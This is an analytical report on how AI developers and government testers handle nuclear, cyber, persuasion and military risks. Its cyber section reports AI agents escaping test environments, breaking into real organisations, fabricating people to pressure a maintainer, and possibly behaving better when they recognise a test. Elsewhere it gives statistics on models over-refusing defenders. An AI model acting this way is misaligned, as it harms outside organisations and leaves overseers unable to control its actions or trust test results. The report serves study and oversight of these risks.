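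By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It hasn't published that percentage, which matters as much as the detection rate. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the attempts it checks, but runs on only half of the traffic, catches about 47% of all attempts.

The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but it soon did in real conversations. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a method called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. One question about a weapons programme can look suspicious, but a batch of similar questions during a crisis is more easily recognised as interest in current events. Anthropic did not report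 how many of these false alarms there were, so there is no published false alarm rate for live use.

The only correct detections in live use that Anthropic describes were of prompts from its own staff. Some of its red-teamers, who didn't know about the classifier, were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier identified them. In one respect this is a better test than the artificial set, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers had no access to nuclear secrets either, so they could only imitate what an outsider thinks a weapons builder would ask.

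### What neither side can see

The NNSA's list is the standard for the classifier, and Anthropic can't check it. The company can measure how closely the classifier follows the list, which is roughly what the 94.8% describes, but it can't tell what the list omits. Some indicators may be secret. A question about an obscure material or measurement might alarm a weapons designer because its significance is not public, and the NNSA could not put that question on a list for uncleared staff.

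Unlike the developer, the agency knows which questions matter, but it sees artificial prompts instead of the conversations people have with Claude. It could not have learned from the test set that news events would set off the classifier, or how students phrase their homework.

If a user asks one of the questions that the NNSA had to leave off the list, Anthropic has the conversation but no reason to look at it, and the NNSA, which would recognise the question at once, never receives it. More artificial prompts would not help as long as they are based on examples the agency can share.

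The NNSA could narrow this gap by running the finished classifier on secret prompts inside its own secure environment and telling Anthropic only the miss rate. If the classifier caught every one of 300 varied secret prompts, the rule of three would put the miss rate for such prompts below 1%. A bad result would be harder to act on, because Anthropic would not know what the classifier had missed. The agency would have to repair the classifier or find a hint that it could declassify.

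### Whether there is anything to guard

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a background in nuclear safety and regards the project as security theatre. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

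Khlaaf's premise is plausible, because Anthropic has no lawful way to put classified documents into a public model, but her conclusion goes too far. A model can help by collecting and explaining public material, and the *Progressive* affair suggests that a patient person could get further with such material than the government wanted. A classifier may also reveal that somebody is trying to build a weapon, even when the model's answers would be useless to them. Her argument still bears on how much risk the classifier removes. The best evidence on that is the NNSA's results, which are not public.

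Anthropic now seems to give the danger less weight. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version drops radiological and nuclear risks without giving a reason, and suggest that the company may have come to think such risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The policy includes weapons development as one field where automated research could be dangerous, but for now the company evaluates only automated research on AI.

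The usage policy still bans nuclear weapons work, but the scaling policy contains no nuclear threshold that would oblige the company to respond if the NNSA reported that a new model could help develop a bomb.

### After the order of February 2026

Three days after the new policy appeared, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, during a dispute over military use. The Associated Press's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that the defence secretary also said he was designating the company a supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that agencies already relying on Claude got six months to phase it out. One of them was the Energy Department, which oversees the NNSA and was trying out Claude for coding at its Idaho laboratory.

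The order could easily cover the nuclear tests too, since NNSA staff have to run Claude to test it. A trade press article noted this problem within a week (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither side seems to have said publicly whether the partnership survived.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Some classified cooperation continued despite the dispute. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes recent joint testing with US agencies, though the tests looked for weaknesses in the government's computers, not nuclear knowledge in the model. But Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has sections on chemical and biological risks and none on nuclear risk, though the February policy change could explain the omission.

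### Other developers and CAISI

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for working with the NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced a nuclear classifier made this way.

A broader channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests commercial models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These followed earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

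These are the conditions a nuclear test needs, but the announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it isn't evidence that such tests take place. The White House's separate voluntary framework for testing new models also doesn't show whether they take place. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking capabilities, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that its text was still secret.

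### What Anthropic would keep without the agency

Anthropic relies on the NNSA for nearly all of its measurement in this area. If the NNSA stopped testing, the company would have no authoritative estimate of its next model's knowledge of weapons design, and the results for older models would soon be a poor guide to newer ones.

Recognition would last longer, because Anthropic has the indicators, the classifier and the traffic, and can keep improving how the classifier handles news and homework without help. But only the agency can add indicators or point out that one is outdated, so the classifier would slowly get worse at detecting the threat as it changes, and the company would have no way to notice.

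The knowledge needed to judge a conversation depends on its subject. Anthropic's staff were able to decide that conversations about the Middle East were harmless because they knew the news and how people use Claude. An analyst with a physics degree can assess a technical exchange that might be a student's or a weapons engineer's, but only as far as the public literature allows. Beyond that, someone with a clearance has to read the conversation, and Anthropic has not described a procedure for showing conversations to the NNSA.

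## Offensive cyber skills: restricted in the product, exercised in the test

Anyone can learn how to break into computers from public sources, whereas the design of nuclear weapons is secret. Many people do it lawfully for a living, working for companies that hire them to attack the companies' own systems and report the weaknesses. An AI developer can also hire such people, who understand the forbidden use. Its problem is that the forbidden use closely resembles a permitted one.

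Someone repairing a program has to find the flaw, work out what an intruder could do with it, and often demonstrate it to the program's maintainers. An intruder also has to find the flaw and confirm that it can be exploited. A model has therefore already given most of its help by the time the first person writes a fix or the intruder breaks in.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues against bans on whole topics because they turn away legitimate defenders and fail when someone disguises a request or splits it into parts. It also advises against relying only on a user's intent. It proposes judging the technical content of a request by how much it contributes to an attack, how risky and complex it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Most of the researchers work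 at Irregular, which builds cyber tests for AI developers and whose test environment was involved in some of the incidents described below.

How often legitimate users ask matters because it affects who benefits from an answer. Let p be the share of malicious people among those who ask for a certain kind of help, B the benefit of helping a legitimate user and H the harm of helping an attacker. Answering does more good than harm if

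(1 − p)B > pH,

or, put differently, if H is less than (1 − p)/p times B. If one person in 1,000 is malicious, the harm may be up to 999 times the benefit. If the developer checks who its users are and so reduces the share to one in 100,000, the limit rises to 99,999 times. Nobody can measure B and H this precisely, but the calculation shows why a developer might give the same answer to one group of users and refuse it to another.

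### Access for vetted defenders

Anthropic sorts the cyber requests it blocks into two groups, according to Cycode, a security company that takes part in its access programme. Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, have little or no defensive value and stay blocked even for verified users. High-risk dual-use work is clearly useful to defenders but could also help attackers, so Anthropic unblocks it only for professionals it has verified.

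Anthropic calls this the Cyber Verification Program. Starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, it has three levels of access instead of one. Enterprise customers, and organisations that connect their own software to the models, can apply for any level. Individuals, including independent researchers, can get only the level called Defense Access. Anthropic asks applicants to prove who they are, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their level requires.

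An earlier version of Anthropic's terms also required participants to let the company retain their data. A developer can use retained conversations to check what its vetted users did. The conversations could also provide harmless requests that look like attacks, the examples a classifier most needs to avoid false alarms.

In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. At the same time it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, adds that only users in the highest access tiers could use it. OpenAI asks organisations how they intend to use the programme, and their answers become part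 of the contract. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, to evaluate the model's skills and safeguards.

Anthropic first gave its strongest models to a much smaller group. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that secure critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the aim was to give them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic has since extended access to more defenders.

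Vetting checks a person or an organisation once, so it doesn't detect misuse in individual requests. A thief who takes over a verified account, or a dishonest employee at a verified organisation, gets the same help as an honest applicant. The developer therefore still needs staff and classifiers that can recognise an attack, though they have far fewer users to watch.

Governments can also restrict access more tightly than the developer would. In June 2026 dozens of security leaders warned that a federal crackdown on Anthropic, meant to avert AI-driven hacking, could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the crackdown set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

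### How often defenders are refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from cyber defenders. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were defensive, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%.

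The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues emphasise vocabulary, but the great majority of refusals were of requests without alarming words such as "exploit". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained such words and 11.2% of the others. Given the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, only about 120 requests can have contained them, and these account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Consistent with this, the team found that a statistical model that used the general meaning of a request predicted refusals well, while one that used only the alarming words and claims of authorisation did little better than chance.

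The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statements of authorisation from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statements were probably part of the cause. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to distrust the claim. By the same arithmetic, the highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both alarming words and a statement of authorisation, comes from only about ten requests.

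A model has good reason to ignore a claim that an attacker could easily type, but little reason to treat the user as more suspicious for making it. The tiered programmes avoid the problem by checking users' identities outside the conversation.

The three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals and identified all refusals by matching phrases, which can mislabel answers. A more recent case suggests that the problem persists, though it doesn't show how common it is. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and the company tried to investigate using commercial models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model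 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events.

Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's access programme. Such programmes work best for organisations that enrol early, because a company may not know that it needs unrestricted help until it is under attack and has no time to apply.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose a model without restrictions. How true this is depends on how capable the unrestricted models are. If they are nearly as capable as the restricted ones, a refusal barely hinders an attacker. If the restricted models are well ahead, refusals deny attackers something important, which may justify some mistaken refusals. GLM 5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation of logs, but that is weak evidence of how well it would carry out a difficult attack.

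### Tests that reached real systems

The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off its cyber classifiers so they wouldn't hold the models back. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

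OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in software inside the test environment, got online and looked for material that would help them complete the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained control of some of its production systems and copied private code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

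The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access.

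Claude generally mistook the real systems for part of the exercise and got in using basic methods. In the most serious incident, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had no classifiers in these tests but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions.

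The first search missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while collecting records for outside reviewers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

AISI had an incident of its own in the last week of July. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but says that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

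Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a weak basis for predicting how often the models would do it again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

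| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Effect outside the test | Break-in at Hugging Face, misuse of accounts elsewhere | Four break-ins | 19 actions, no resulting harm found |
| How it came to light | Alert eight days after the break-in began | Search of old records | Alert on the fourth day |

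### Harm from testing and harm from poor isolation

Anthropic's incidents are the clearest cases of poor isolation. If the environment had been sealed, as both companies believed it was, Claude could have made the same attempts without reaching anyone. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied mainly on the environment's configuration and reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A closed network would also have prevented the incident at AISI, which had deliberately opened the connection because real attackers have one. AISI says it had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision.

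OpenAI's incident is harder to blame on poor isolation alone. A test of how well a model finds unknown flaws has to run inside software that probably contains some, and nobody knows before the test whether the model can find them. Such a test therefore carries some risk even in a well-built environment, and the risk grows with the ability it measures.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. On 26 June, agents in the same evaluation took over an internal service. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The company discovered the takeover only on 5 July, after the service had failed. It repaired the weakness it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account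 as one of failing both to notice signs and to act on them. Better judgement could have prevented the break-in even if the company had kept testing the same capabilities.

OpenAI's report also describes similar behaviour outside cyber tests. In May, agents in ordinary training runs looked for ways around the network restrictions because they could not get files they needed. One was working on a spreadsheet and another needed a protein database. A developer that gave up offensive cyber tests but kept training capable agents in the same environment would still have faced this risk, and would have known less about what those agents could do.

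The design of a test can make an agent more likely to go outside its rules. Anthropic notes that cyber tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. At AISI, some agents received faulty instructions implying that no permitted solution existed. Some of OpenAI's tasks in May were accidentally impossible. An agent that can't succeed within the rules has more reason to look for a solution outside them, though some agents at AISI did so even when they had what they needed.

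The models' dispositions also contributed. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the oldest model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped once it was convinced the system was real. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes Anthropic as most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness.

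To look for a cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could score well by cheating. It then put this model into imitations of the recent incidents, with another language model making up the result of every command. The model tried to break out and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Since no command ran on a real computer, the experiment could not harm anyone. This kind of simulation is useful for studying what a model is inclined to do, but it would be much less useful for measuring skill, because a language model can't reliably predict whether a difficult attack would work.

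Switching off safeguards for the test was also part of the cause. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. Leaving those safeguards on would also block the exercise, but a tester can let the model attack the practice target freely and still stop it from doing anything elsewhere. Anthropic built a classifier to do this. If a model tries to leave the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

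Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to work in a sealed environment by default, monitor every run live, check that each task has a solution, and give the model an instruction stating which targets are allowed. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which was a false claim about the environment rather than an instruction about targets.

These measures don't cover the vetted partners who also run Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. These partners do defensive work on real networks, where a sealed environment is often impossible. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing rules for them. A sealed test may also understate what a model could do for an attacker who is online. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and aims to allow only the connections the test needs.

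### What went unmeasured during the pause

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause. External ones, which test unreleased models in other organisations' environments, were suspended for "several weeks", Reuters reports, and had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training exercises, and a few of those were still waiting for review at the end of August.

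On 20 July, OpenAI disabled the evaluation involved in the break-in, and on 25 July it stopped all work with the research model. It did not let even lower-risk cyber tests restart automatically. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert on 28 July and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

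For a few weeks, two leading developers and the British government's testers had all suspended some of the tests that best show what a model could do in an attack. Anthropic hasn't listed the tests it postponed or the models it would have tested. It says outside partners offer an independent assessment and more varied environments than it could build alone. Pausing their tests therefore removed a check on the company's own results. The pause applied only to unreleased models, about which the least is known.

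The pause had much the same effect as a ban on evaluation, but it was temporary, and the staff and test environments were still there when it ended. It may also have set testing back less than continuing would have. A developer whose tests break into other companies is likely to face demands for a permanent ban, and under such a ban it would lose far more than a few weeks of measurements.

### After testing resumed

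In mid-October Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. The arrangement could help uncover incidents like the fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January and which Anthropic found only because it was preparing records for METR.

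XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models recognise when they are being tested. If the second is right, good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, and testers would have to rely more on isolation.

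In December AISI published the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike the small, weakly defended one on which AISI tested Claude in April. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

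AISI ran this test with the models' safeguards off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because more money, better tools or a human guide could improve it. But real attacks might succeed less often, because the test network had no human defenders, had some protections turned off for technical reasons, and was smaller and simpler than most companies' systems. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

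Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, told organisations to reconsider their defences because of the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his warning that the test doesn't show AI could evade a capable security team. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although the restrictions on the public versions are mainly meant to prevent such help.

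## Political persuasion and military use: barred by policy, hard to see

No law stops a developer from measuring how well its model changes people's minds. OpenAI stopped doing this in April 2025, although it still forbids using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid some military and surveillance uses. Those limits are harder to enforce because the customer works on classified networks that most of the developer's staff are not allowed to see.

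### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's procedure for deciding which dangerous capabilities to measure before a release and when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each rated from "low" to "critical". OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, even though its recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted.

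Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. "New" means that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It referred to the definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one.

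The most natural reason for the exclusion is severity. The definition counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a manipulated election would qualify only if it led to one of those on a huge scale. OpenAI was therefore deciding what kind of harm to count, and its decision is not evidence of how persuasive its models are.

In place of the category, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company relies on three things:

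- its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave;
- restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying;
- investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations, in which someone hides who is behind a political message.

OpenAI also supports technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-made content came from, because it thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe read the change similarly, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

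OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" levels at the same time, saying they had played no practical part in its work. A "medium" score for persuasion had apparently not triggered any safeguards. Outsiders still lost a published persuasion score for each new model and any commitment by OpenAI to act if that score rose.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi raised the better objection, that persuasion had not even become a "research category". OpenAI created these categories for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it promised to keep developing tests for them. It moved nuclear weapons into one, although it can't fully study them without access to secrets. OpenAI can study persuasion without such access, and it had been testing it for more than a year.

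The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still applied in September 2026, when the company's *Path to Astra* referred readers to it. By then OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. In October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that, according to the company, current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

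OpenAI returned to persuasion in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

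### What an outside test measured

Other people have measured persuasion despite OpenAI's decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team, mainly from Oxford University and AISI, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

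In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then spent a median of 14 minutes exchanging text messages with a person or a model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI moved it.

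| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were also coached by practising against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance.

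The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted opinion change, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

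A fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation four and a half months later.

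The study makes it hard to argue, under OpenAI's criteria, that persuasion can't be measured. It also gives some reason to call the risk new, since a model can do an expert's work at far lower cost and in any number of conversations at once. The rapid fading of the effect supports OpenAI, because harm that wears off is easier to remedy, although a campaign only needs the effect to last until polling day. The severity of the risk remains uncertain, because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and a campaign would first have to find people willing to have one. Hackenburg and colleagues think that reaching people may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

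The AI's success in these experiments is compatible with Anthropic's finding that even the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 could not run an influence campaign on its own. A model that can win an argument with a willing partner may still be unable to create convincing accounts, find an audience and keep the operation hidden for months.

The experiments also suggest what covert persuasion might look like, which investigators could not learn by watching for misuse. An operator who wants a model to pass for a person would have to slow it down, and participants rated the slowed AI as more human. On these figures, the slowed model would lose its lead over expert humans, but the operator could still run thousands of conversations at the level of a coached debating champion. Investigators therefore can't count on unusually long, fast replies to reveal covert persuasion.

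The AISI team published 24 example conversations and the measures it had calculated from the rest. AISI does not share the remaining transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labeled with their effect on opinion could be used to train more persuasive models.

### What investigators find without a threshold

A company can catch an influence operation without a capability threshold. OpenAI lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among its tools for monitoring models after release. An investigator can notice a group of accounts requesting hundreds of posts on one theme in the voices of different invented citizens, without knowing whether the posts would change anyone's mind. OpenAI cited its February 2025 report on misuse as an example of this work when it dropped persuasion from the framework.

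Such reports can also reveal new methods. Hackenburg and colleagues write that covert operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations with members of the public, and cite Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 among their sources. Their experiments measured this kind of persuasion. A misuse report can show that somebody is trying a method, and an experiment can then show how well it might work.

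Abuse is harder to recognize than these examples suggest, because most political persuasion is legitimate. A charity, a student preparing for a debate and a covert operation may all ask for the ten best arguments for a carbon tax. The covert operation is abusing the model because it hides who is speaking, but it does so on a social network, outside the conversation the developer can read. An investigator has to connect the user's account with the posts that appear there.

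The greater weakness of the reports is that they count only the operations somebody found. If a company reports 10 operations one year and 20 the next, the number of operations may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while investigators found twice as many of them. A short list also doesn't show that there is little misuse.

Two investigators working separately can estimate what both have missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. If an AI company finds n₁ operations, a social network finds n₂ that used the same company's models, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

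n₁n₂ / m.

In an invented example, the AI company finds 20 operations and the network finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The company has therefore found 40% of the network's operations. If it also found 40% of all operations, the total is 20 / 0.4, or 50. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 operations are on neither list.

The estimate is too low if the companies tip each other off, because their lists then overlap more than they would if the companies searched independently. It is also too low if some operations are hidden too well for either company to find. And it doesn't cover operations that run a downloadable model on their own computers, which leave nothing in any developer's records. Companies could still make their reports more informative by stating how many operations they discovered themselves and how many they learned about from others.

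OpenAI is right that monitoring is necessary here, since no test before release can identify a covert operator. But monitoring is a poor substitute for measuring how persuasive a model is. If a new model doubled the effect of each conversation, the number of operations on the list might stay the same while each did more damage.

### What Anthropic refused

OpenAI can read the conversations on its ordinary service, whether or not it has measured how persuasive its models are, but it often can't read its military customers' conversations.

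By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude. On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

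Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democracy, however well the technology works. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for defence, but says that today's AI is too unreliable to power them and that proper oversight is lacking. Anthropic offered to work with the Department on reliability, but he says the Department did not accept.

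The weapons refusal therefore depends partly on how often the systems make errors, and Amodei published no error rates. Anthropic would struggle to measure them well alone, because military rules call for testing such systems in realistic conditions and an AI company has neither the weapons nor the ranges. If Anthropic refuses the use and the Department declines joint research, the company can hardly learn when its objection no longer applies.

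Anthropic accepted nearly everything else, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei estimated in a CBS interview, relayed by PPC Land, that the company already supported 98 or 99% of potential uses. Fortune also reported a ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" applications, which is difficult to reconcile with Amodei's claim that there were only two exceptions. Fortune gave the example of the American raid against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, where any direct involvement of Claude in gunfire would probably have broken that ban. Checking whether Claude was involved in this way would require knowing what it was asked during a secret operation.

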